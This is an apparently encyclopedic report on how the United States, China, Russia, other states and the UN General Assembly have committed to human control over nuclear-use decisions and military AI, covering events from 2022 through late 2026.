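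The two readouts differ mainly in what surrounds the sentence. The White House reported that both leaders wanted to address the risks of AI and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and the Chinese government left this out. The omission fits Zhao's remark about Chinese dislike of "responsible" military practices. Both readouts have the presidents promising to manage competition "responsibly", so the word itself was not the difficulty. China's published position after Lima therefore covered nuclear weapons, but only the American summary included the statement on other military uses of AI.

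The Lima sentence is also narrower than the texts China had not joined. The Western promise of 2022 and the Seoul text both refer to "all actions", while the Lima sentence refers only to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Sullivan has since described the statement in stronger terms than it contains. In a television interview in February 2026, Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that their countries "would ensure" that the decision never passed to an AI. According to the readouts, they only affirmed or stressed the need for human control of that decision. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a broader accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Neither government published that promise, which would rule out uses of AI in warning and planning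 that the Lima sentence leaves open.

### Who proposed it, and what China resisted

The evidence suggests that the United States proposed the statement. Sullivan had raised the idea in 2023, Dean had asked China for the pledge in May 2024, and The Washington Times described a Chinese commitment to keep humans in the loop as one of Washington's goals for the AI talks. In his January 2026 essay *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) gave the statement as an example of what Washington could achieve despite Chinese scepticism of "US risk-reduction proposals". He does not say who drafted the final sentence, but he says that he and his Chinese counterpart prepared the Geneva talks together for their presidents.

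His accounts differ on how long the negotiations took. In the essay he wrote of "more than a year of negotiation", but in the interview a month later he said "nearly a year". The Woodside and Lima meetings were a year and a day apart, so the first figure would mean that negotiations began before Woodside and the second that they began afterwards. He also placed the Geneva talks in the summer of 2024, though they were in May. These are ordinary slips of memory, but they make his accounts weak evidence of when each side changed its position.

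Sullivan gives two reasons for China's resistance. The first is distrust. He says Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. China's silence on the three proposals of November 2023 is consistent with this, as is Stewart's remark that the two governments disagreed about whether openness makes nuclear rivals safer.

The second reason is Russia. According to Sullivan, Moscow had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and an agreement with Washington on AI and nuclear weapons would have shown a gap between Russia and China. Two days after the Geneva talks, Vladimir Putin was in China on a state visit, where he and Xi agreed to deepen their partnership. The timing makes Sullivan's explanation plausible, but it is an American official's reading of Chinese motives, and no Chinese negotiator has confirmed it in the accounts above.

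### Why China agreed

The explanation American officials mentioned most readily for China's consent was a shared fear of accidents. Campbell said in June 2024 that both nations understood "on some level" the challenges AI posed to military command and control, particularly for nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, as saying in March 2024 that countries should keep relevant weapon systems "under human control at all times".

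But the Chinese delegates in Geneva reportedly treated the dangers of runaway AI as theoretical. The Washington Times also reported a different worry in Chinese military writings, that AI could weaken China's nuclear forces. According to testimony to a US congressional commission, AI could help an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines by processing large amounts of sensor data. A promise that humans will decide on nuclear use does not reduce that danger.

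China's policy of no first use also made the pledge easy to accept. A government that intends to use nuclear weapons only after suffering a nuclear attack has less need to decide within minutes, and so less reason to let a machine decide. But the policy also gave Beijing a reason to withhold the pledge. Jeremy Chan, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought in May 2024 that China agreed with the principle but might be reluctant to say so while the United States refused to commit to no first use or to reduce its stockpile. If China was holding out for either concession, it did not get one at Lima, since neither appears in the readouts.

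This explanation has another difficulty. Stewart said China appeared to be acquiring the ability to launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before the missiles land. China had said in 2019 that it did not need this ability. A force that launches on warning has the same short deadline as the American president, so a promise of human control would restrict it more than it would under a policy of pure retaliation.

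China's wish to appear responsible explains the form of the agreement better than its content. China would not sign up to standards that Washington had written or that US allies were hosting, but at Lima Xi made the statement as one of two equal leaders. In the Chinese readout, he listed treating each other as equals and shouldering "the responsibilities of major countries" among the lessons of the past four years. An article on the website of CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the result an "important consensus" and a "clear red line" for the military use of AI. The article credits both presidents, which presents the principle as partly China's own.

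The remaining explanation is that the statement was easy to agree to and that Biden wanted a success before he left office. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it "a big victory" for him. Sullivan has given conflicting accounts of how easy it was. He wrote in January 2026 that with the Chinese government there is "no such thing as low-hanging fruit", but a month later he described this agreement as "relatively low hanging fruit".

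China could have made the promise just as easily at Woodside or in Seoul, so ease alone does not explain why it agreed in Lima. By then the wording was narrower than in Seoul, the United States was the only other party, and the US presidency was about to change hands. Both presidents spoke that day of keeping relations stable during the transition, and according to the Chinese readout they expressed readiness to "ensure a smooth transition". A modest agreement served that aim and committed China to nothing that Trump could use against it. This explanation best fits the timing, but it is inferred from the sequence of events. When Sullivan was asked in Lima how Beijing had come to change its position, he told reporters, "You'd have to go to them on it."

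## What has happened to the US–China statement since 2025?

Donald Trump returned to office two months after the Lima meeting. He does not appear to have either rejected or repeated the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on there. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, his administration renewed the promise of human control over nuclear use, but only on behalf of the United States. Chinese officials have mostly spoken about human control of weapons or of AI in general. The closest thing to a new joint commitment is an oral one, which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described on television in November 2026.

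### South Korea and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. The White House presented the result as a trade deal in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), whose first commitments concern fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and American semiconductor companies.

The two presidents met again during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and this time AI came up. Bessent said that Washington and Beijing were discussing "guardrails" for its use, according to The Pioneer's *Donald Trump claims fantastic trade deals with China during Beijing talks* (2026). But the White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), leaves out AI. It mentions nuclear weapons only in saying that Trump and Xi agreed that Iran cannot have one and that North Korea should give up its own.

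They also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither of two nuclear powers has a reason to strike first. But the White House used the phrase to introduce a list that was mostly about aircraft, soybeans and beef, so it seems to have meant the relationship as a whole.

These omissions are weak evidence that Trump had dropped the Lima principle. White House fact sheets advertise what a president has won, and a sentence his predecessor negotiated adds little to that. At about the same time, the administration was telling the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop, so it evidently did not object to the substance. But it had stopped presenting the principle as something the United States and China held in common.

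### China's white paper and its diplomats

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the Chinese government wrote that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions, and that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility".

This passage covers more weapons than the Lima sentence, but it does not mention nuclear weapons, and the word "relevant" leaves open which systems it covers. It also does not say that people must decide whether to use a weapon. The requirement for responsibility could be met by holding a commander responsible afterwards for a strike that a machine had chosen. The requirement for control is stronger, but its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions, and a machine that a government had authorised to act would not obviously breach it. The passage is also phrased as a rule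 for everyone, while at Lima Xi was speaking for one of the two countries concerned.

The wording is close to what Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, had said in March 2024, eight months before Lima. China had returned to its older and more general language, at least in this passage. The association's factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no Chinese statement after Lima on the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also reports that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

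Chinese diplomats continued to make similar statements. In June 2026, Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and that weapons should remain under human control. The Straits Times reported his speech in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Strategic stability is a nuclear term, so Shen clearly had nuclear weapons in mind among others, but the reported remark is about weapons in general.

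None of this is a retreat from Lima. Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that the Lima principle was an important point of agreement between the two countries, even though both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry is an obvious office to develop the principle because it handles both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for the issue.

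### The Washington summit of September 2026

Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026), he told Trump that the two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The statement was again about AI in general.

The White House announced that the presidents had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Either could become a place to discuss nuclear decisions, and a group of American and Chinese experts had just published proposals that would build on the Lima statement, though neither government has endorsed them. But agreeing to talk doesn't limit what either government can automate in the meantime, and an incident channel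 helps only after something has gone wrong.

Past experience with such channels is discouraging. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military crisis line in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She argues that no Chinese official wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. That would be too slow during a nuclear attack, when a decision to launch would have to be made in minutes.

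According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had also agreed at the summit to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Five days after the meeting, Trump signed an executive order making the change, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). American officials now use "SI" for any AI, not only for future systems more intelligent than people.

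### What Bessent and Trump said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and before their joint meeting with Vladimir Putin. Trump, Bessent and Xinhua have given different accounts of what the two presidents agreed or discussed about AI.

Trump spoke first, telling the American broadcaster NBC that day that he and Xi both thought it good to set some limits on AI, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

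Bessent was much more specific on CNBC the next day. He put the agreement in three ways, which differ in scope:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should start a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

The first version covers every military decision, and the other two only major ones. The first also oddly describes the machine as making the decision while a person takes part. The last concerns the start of an operation, so it would allow a commander to launch one and leave the rest to machines. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and was probably not choosing between three rules. But with no official wording to compare them with, outsiders cannot tell which version, if any, the presidents had in mind.

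An interviewer asked Bessent how Washington could cooperate with Beijing on keeping humans involved in military AI decisions and still win the AI race, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Epoch Times, 2026). Bessent replied that the two matters were separate. He counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*.

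At a White House press conference the same day, Trump said, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) by KJZZ, a public radio station in Arizona. Trump spoke of guardrails still to be made, while Bessent described something the presidents had already agreed. KJZZ reported that the administration had given no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

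Trump's remark and Bessent's may refer to different things, a principle for armed forces and a set of rules for AI companies. Trump's other comments fit rules for companies. He told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". The presidents may also have spoken only in general terms about keeping humans involved, and Bessent may have made this sound more definite than it was. Trump acknowledged that they had not discussed definitions, which makes this more likely, since a rule about "major" actions depends on what counts as major.

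### Is there a written text, and did China confirm it?

No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article from Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster. VOA published it in the week after Bessent's interview, when the White House had already issued a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). Frudd asked the White House for more about the agreement and had received no reply when his article appeared. Bessent did say "when it says that both sides agree", as if he were referring to a document. Neither government has made such a document public, if one exists.

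The Chinese government's account is harder to establish because most coverage in other countries' media is second-hand. In the Xinhua report that Rediff cites, Xi urged Trump to keep AI under human control and "prevent security risks associated with AI". This is close to what Xi had said in Washington in September. There is no indication of how Trump answered, and the quoted words do not mention armed forces.

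Other accounts of the Chinese position focus on different subjects. *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, highlights Taiwan and trade from the meeting, and reports that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Beijing's readout. *Trump speaks highly of China visit* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, covers the AI guardrails, but it attributes them to Trump's press conference, partly citing CBS News, and does not present them as a Chinese commitment.

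China has publicly supported human control of AI. It has not denied Bessent's point about military decisions, but there is no sign that it has publicly confirmed it. The White House's passage on military AI at Lima also had no Chinese counterpart. But at Lima the two governments published matching words on nuclear weapons, while after Shenzhen they published no matching words on AI.

### Wider than Lima, and weaker

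| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026, in Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions that use AI, or major military actions |
| Human role | Control | Involvement |
| American source | White House readout | Interview with the Treasury Secretary |
| Chinese source | Foreign Ministry readout, with matching words | No known confirmation |

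Any use of nuclear weapons would be a major military action, so Bessent's rule would cover the Lima case as well as invasions, air campaigns and perhaps large cyberattacks. But Bessent spoke of nuclear weapons as a separate topic, saying that the presidents had discussed how to limit their spread, according to Minval Politika's *Трамп и Си обсудили ограничения на применение искусственного интеллекта в военных целях*. Limiting their spread concerns which countries have the weapons, not who or what decides to use them.

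"Involved" is also weaker than "control". A person who passes on a machine's order is involved in carrying it out. In Lima, the presidents spoke of human control over the decision, which at least implies that someone could decide otherwise.

The wider rule would be much harder to keep. As Sullivan said in 2024, neither government was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, but both are building AI into their conventional forces. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that month that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing the AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. A serious promise about all major operations would therefore require the armed forces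 to check their plans against it. Bessent, as treasury secretary, has no authority over those plans, and his remark gave the Pentagon no instructions.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so they can decide and act faster than an adversary. He supports the understanding, but warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. On that view, the lack of a definition is a bigger problem than the lack of a signature. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, on human responsibility and skills in AI-assisted warfare, might have supplied some of the detail on the American side, but Congress has not passed them.

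Udinmwen reported that the two governments had still not explained the understanding by late November, and there has been little sign of progress since. On 4 December, Trump told an audience at a chip factory in Arizona that super intelligence "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", according to RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026). He also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

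## Why did Russia hold back, and has it now made the pledge?

Russia was the last of the five powers to state the principle, in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference. This was more than three and a half years after the United States, Britain and France made their joint promise. During those years Russia declined to join other governments' texts and objected to particular phrases about human control, but neither amounts to a claim that a machine might decide to use nuclear weapons.

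### Silence and opposition, 2022–2025

Western governments asked for a Russian pledge more than once. Britain encouraged all nuclear states to follow its example in June 2022, and Paul Dean of the US State Department specifically asked Russia and China in May 2024. The Arms Control Association's list of Russian statements begins with a comment to the United Nations, which it dates to December 2024. The evidence for earlier years is mostly indirect. The closest to a reported refusal is Jake Sullivan's remark, made while explaining China's behaviour, that Moscow had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

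In autumn 2025 Russia voted against General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command. This is poor evidence that Russia rejected the principle of human control, because the three Western powers that had already promised it also voted against the resolution.

### The comment to the United Nations

Russia set out its general position in a comment on General Assembly resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2024, so Russia may have sent the comment somewhat later. In an unofficial machine translation quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint". It regarded the human decision-maker as responsible for a decision to use force, and it described several ways people could exercise control.

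Russia then named the terms it wanted to keep out of international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not clearly define them:

- "meaningful human control"
- "forms and degree of human involvement"
- "context-appropriate human control and judgement"
- "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability"

The United States also dislikes the first of these. The third is much closer to the Pentagon's requirement for an appropriate level of human judgment, so Russia was rejecting American-style wording as well.

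The objection has some force, because parties that understand a treaty's wording differently can each claim to be complying. But negotiators often deal with this by defining terms in the treaty itself, and "human control", which Russia was willing to use, has no agreed definition either. Most of the phrases Russia rejected are attempts to specify how much control is enough, or what a machine must be like for a person to control it. Without them, a state can accept human control and decide for itself what that requires.

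The comment is about military AI in general, and the parts that the Arms Control Association describes do not mention nuclear weapons.

### The passage in the 2026 national report

Russia released an advance version of its national report on 2 March 2026, according to Nikolai Sokov's commentary for the European Leadership Network. Much of the report restates older documents, including the 2024 policy on nuclear deterrence. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter article published shortly before the conference, drew attention to a passage that does not restate them.

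The passage begins with existing policy, under which the president of Russia decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia then writes that it maintains "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" at all times, with strict control by its top military and political leaders. It adds that "against the backdrop of technological progress, this approach remains an absolute constant".

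The Arms Control Association quotes a different English version, which it labels an unofficial machine translation. There, human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role", and the leaders exercise "strict oversight" instead of strict control. Involvement that plays a decisive role settles the matter, while "decisive human involvement" is vaguer and could just mean that people are firmly involved. Oversight is weaker than control, since someone overseeing a system may only be watching it, like a human on the loop. Both words probably translate the Russian *kontrol*, which can mean either and often means checking. In both versions, though, Russia claims that human judgment is decisive.

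The analyst who writes Strategic Simplicity had not seen the line elsewhere and believed that Russia had not said anything similar before, which is consistent with the Arms Control Association's chronology. The new part was the statement about human judgment, which Russia presented as something that technology would not change. The president's authority was already established, as Russia pointed out by citing its Military Doctrine.

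The passage leaves much open. It refers to "technological progress" without naming AI. "The field of nuclear weapons" covers more than the decision to use them, but Russia does not list any actions in that field that a person must perform, whereas the Western powers promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision. If human judgment only has to be decisive, machines could do everything the Russian government considers less than decisive, perhaps including assessing a warning. Russia also wrote in the present tense, describing a practice, much as the Western powers did in 2022 when they called their promise consistent with long-standing policy.

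The passage also does not explain how Russia ensures any of this. The same is true of what Russia wrote in the same report about the nuclear weapons it has deployed in Belarus. Critics had asked whether the deployment breaks the NPT's ban on transferring nuclear weapons, especially after remarks by Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, that were hard to reconcile with Russian denials. Russia replied that control over its weapons is "centralized in all cases" and that it does not transfer control to anyone. Strategic Simplicity describes this as an attempt to settle the question "via assertion rather than explanation". The two passages address different concerns, since a weapon can be under Moscow's sole control whether or not a person makes the decision to use it.

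Russia did little to advertise the statement once the conference began. Belousov (2026), the head of the Russian delegation, did not mention AI or human control in his 5 May speech to the committee on nuclear disarmament. He referred delegates to two Russian working papers for the wording Russia wanted in a final document. Strategic Simplicity had expressed hope that the passage would make human control a subject on which Russia and other NPT members could agree, since many states without nuclear weapons were asking for it.

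Russia has now made a pledge, but it differs from the Western powers' pledge. It has endorsed the principle of human control in its own document and wording, and has not accepted anyone else's account of which actions the principle covers.

### Why it took so long

The war in Ukraine is the most obvious reason Russia was absent from the 2022 working paper, in which the three Western governments condemned the invasion. But the war does not explain why Russia made no separate statement. Such a statement would not have required Moscow to accept criticism of the war, and Russia was still fighting when it finally made one.

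A second possibility is that Russia does not join initiatives that Western governments lead. Its diplomats do not oppose declarations as such. Belousov told the conference that Russia had initiated the five powers' January 2022 statement on preventing nuclear war, and he accused the three Western powers of moving away from it. The Arms Control Association describes Russia's approach to regulating military AI as generally unilateral. This explanation fits the form of the 2026 statement, because a national report needs no co-author. It explains the timing less well, since Russia could have written the same sentences in 2022. Perhaps a statement soon after the Western appeals would have looked like a concession, though no Russian official has given that as the reason.

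Russia also links disarmament to the wider political and military situation. Belousov argued that no disarmament measure can be considered apart from it, and that no model for reducing nuclear danger will work until the nuclear powers deal with the "root causes" of their conflicts. According to Strategic Simplicity, Russia made a similar argument about risk reduction in its national report and ruled out pursuing such measures through the group of five powers. Sokov also found, in his commentary for the European Leadership Network, that Russia had been reluctant to go further in the five powers' discussions.

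But linkage doesn't explain the long delay, because Russia made its statement in 2026, when by its own account conditions were worse than before. New START had expired in February, and Belousov called relations among the nuclear powers "deplorable". Linkage better explains why Russia would not negotiate a joint pledge. The same report lists measures that Russia carries out anyway, such as launch notifications and communication lines, and the statement on human judgment is similarly something Russia was willing to declare without a deal.

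### Ambiguity and the Perimeter system

Russia may also have seen some value in leaving it unclear whether people would always make the decision to launch. An enemy hoping to prevent retaliation by killing Russia's leaders has to consider whether the weapons might be launched without them, and the less it knows, the riskier the attack looks. A promise that people will always decide whether to launch could make such an attack slightly more tempting.

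The Soviet Union built a system for exactly this situation. It is called Perimeter, and in the West it is better known as the "dead hand", the name under which the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence discussed it in 2021. The Soviet armed forces put it into service in the mid-1980s. According to accounts that former Soviet officers gave after the Cold War, it worked in roughly this way:

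1. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
3. If there had been explosions and the high command was silent, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers on duty in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers decided to go ahead, they would launch special rockets that carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. As these flew across the country, they would send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

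In these accounts the system is semi-automatic, with machines establishing that the conditions have been met and people making the final decision. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was still on duty. How it works today is secret, including whether the officers in the bunker still have a real choice.

If the officers have a choice, Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, but that human is not the president. This is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It is hard to reconcile with Russia's statement that the president makes the decision, unless switching the system on counts as making it. It also fits poorly with strict control by the highest leaders, because the system is meant for when they are dead or out of reach.

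The Western wording would be even harder for Russia to adopt, because the sensors in step two perform an action critical to informing the decision, and Russia would have had to argue that people control that action. "Decisive" involvement is easier to claim, since the officers' choice comes last. Perimeter could therefore help explain Russia's wording, though there is no direct evidence that the drafters had it in mind. It cannot explain the date, because Russia had the system before 2022 and has not announced giving it up.

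More recent reports suggest that Russia wants to keep its options open. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reported in November 2026 that Russia was cautious about formal restrictions on nuclear command systems because they could limit its freedom of action. A month earlier, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that some countries were set on militarising AI and that Russia had to be ready, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Neither report conflicts with the March 2026 statement, which restricts very little.

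The simplest explanation for Russia's timing is that, after the Lima meeting of November 2024, it was the only one of the five powers that had not affirmed human control over nuclear use in some form. Lima also opened the gap between Moscow and Beijing that Sullivan thought China had wanted to avoid. The review conference gave Russia a reason to publish a report and a chance to look responsible. Sokov judged that Russia was in a "visibly stronger position" than a year earlier, largely because of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, and Strategic Simplicity noted how hard Russia worked in the report to contrast its own conduct with that of the United States. A sentence on human judgment helped Russia draw that contrast without giving anything up. This explanation is inferred from the order of events, and Russia has not explained its timing.

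### The talks before Shenzhen

In the autumn of 2026 it seemed possible that Russia would make the pledge jointly with China and the United States. On 11 November the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three countries were discussing AI in nuclear command and control as they prepared for a meeting of their presidents in Shenzhen. They aimed to agree on controlling the use of AI in the nuclear field, according to a summary of the report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026).

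The officials had reportedly been talking for weeks. They had largely set aside the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons and were looking for subjects on which the three could agree. A Korean correspondent in Beijing gave more of the detail: 최, in *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, listed these topics from the same report:

- keeping final human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons
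- the use of AI in critical weapon systems
- a ban on AI-enabled cyberattacks that disrupt nuclear command and communications
- a joint statement against nuclear war
- advance notice of missile launches

The cyberattack ban would have gone beyond the existing pledges, which limit what a government does with its own weapons. It would have protected each side's command system from the others. It would also have been hard to police, because attackers can hide their identity.

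Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought launch notification was the area most likely to produce a practical result. China had drawn criticism in July for test-firing a missile from a nuclear-powered submarine without the usual notice. An agreement on notification would have changed what at least one government does, and other states could have checked whether it complied.

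The three governments wanted different things from the meeting. China saw progress on nuclear questions as a way to steady its relations with the United States, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. It also objected to discussing nuclear disarmament, though Peskov said Russia was ready to discuss it. China wanted each president to read a prepared statement, while the Trump administration wanted a freer conversation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

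The reports about AI deserve some caution. Kommersant, Vedomosti and 최 all summarised one article, so their agreement does not confirm it. The Kremlin and the Chinese Foreign Ministry had publicly confirmed only that the three governments were in contact about a meeting. Before the Woodside meeting in 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that a pledge was imminent, but it came a year later. Such reports may accurately describe what officials are discussing without reliably predicting what leaders will sign.

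### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November for about an hour and a half and issued a declaration of four short points. The full text, which Xinhua published the same day, doesn't mention AI, human control or nuclear command. The first three points cover United Nations reform, producing more refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials and the limits of the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest.

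Only the fourth point is about nuclear weapons. In it, the three presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement from 1985, and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The five powers had already endorsed that statement in January 2022, so the dialogue was the only new undertaking.

None of the three governments has said why the subject of AI disappeared. Russia's reported caution could explain it, but so could a lack of time or a wish to limit the text to subjects that needed no detailed negotiation. Officials may also never have drafted a clause. Trump and Xi discussed AI separately that day, which led to an understanding that Scott Bessent described on television and that did not include Russia.

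At his news conference after the summit, Putin acknowledged that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) paraphrased him. He was speaking about the whole declaration, including the part on petroleum, and not about nuclear weapons in particular. A clause on human control would have been no more enforceable than the rest, but it would have given Washington and Beijing better grounds to complain about a breach than Russia's own national report does.

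The Russian magazine Expert's list of the subjects that Putin said the presidents had covered does not include AI. The three governments could still raise it in the dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters noted that the declaration has no timetable for that dialogue. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said only that the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level, and Putin said that the presidents had not agreed to meet regularly in this format.

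## How have other states and the United Nations taken up the principle?

Many governments outside the five powers have also endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have each spoken in favour of it, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority to demand it. No nuclear-armed state voted for that demand, although most had already affirmed the principle.

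### The clause adopted in Seoul

About 60 governments endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The Blueprint describes human control of nuclear weapons as "especially crucial", and the rest of the clause, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, repeats word for word the promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. Most of the governments that endorsed the Blueprint have no nuclear weapons, so they were stating what they expect of the states that do.

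The United States had cut the same promise from its own declaration on military AI in 2023, but about 60 governments in Seoul endorsed a text that included it. Among the nuclear-armed states, the association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan as endorsers, and it lists no endorsement by China, Russia or India. Its factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no newer version of the clause from a later summit in the series, so these summits seem to have gone no further on nuclear weapons than the 2024 wording.

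### India and Pakistan

On 3 November 2025 India's delegate told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

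Misri's version covers more decisions, perhaps including when to raise the alert level or move warheads. The earlier version is narrower but plainer, because making a decision requires more of a human than controlling how it is made. Neither version mentions assessing a warning or passing on an order. India's delegate also said in November that AI could improve nuclear command systems, so his government evidently does not see its promise as a reason to keep AI out of them.

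In a written submission to the United Nations on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It supported this principle and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Russia had rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" in the same exercise. "Nuclear-weapon states" usually means the five powers, so, read strictly, the submission supports a rule for others and makes no promise about Pakistan's own weapons. Pakistan came closer to such a promise by endorsing the Seoul text, which covers more steps than either Indian statement.

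The association lists no joint statement by the two countries. One would arguably matter more for them than for the United States and China, because missiles could cross their shared border in minutes.

### North Korea and Israel

The association lists no statement on the subject from North Korea or Israel. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so a promise about who would decide to use them would come close to admitting it has them.

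North Korea rejects any discussion of its nuclear arsenal by other states. Its delegate told the First Committee on 30 October 2025 that no resolution should put its nuclear status "on the table of discussion", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He was objecting to resolutions that called for North Korea to disarm and did not concern AI.

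A law that North Korea adopted in September 2022 gives the country's leader the power to decide on nuclear weapons, but it also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers would follow standing orders, which would be pre-delegation, or it could describe a technical system like the Soviet Perimeter. Either way, the law runs counter to a promise that a political leader will make the decision at the time.

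### What resolution 80/23 demands

Mexico began consulting other governments about a UN resolution in July 2025 and introduced its draft on 30 October. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta presented it with Mexico, and Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland were among the ten states that later co-sponsored it. None of the sponsors has nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the measure as the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

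The full text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution in which the Assembly acts. Until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons, the Assembly:

1. demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI;
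2. urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines affirming this and putting it into practice, and promising that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons";
3. stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
4. puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

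The text uses the word "demands", but it is not binding, because the Assembly can only make recommendations to states about their weapons. The second paragraph asks states to report on their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so any government can decline to report.

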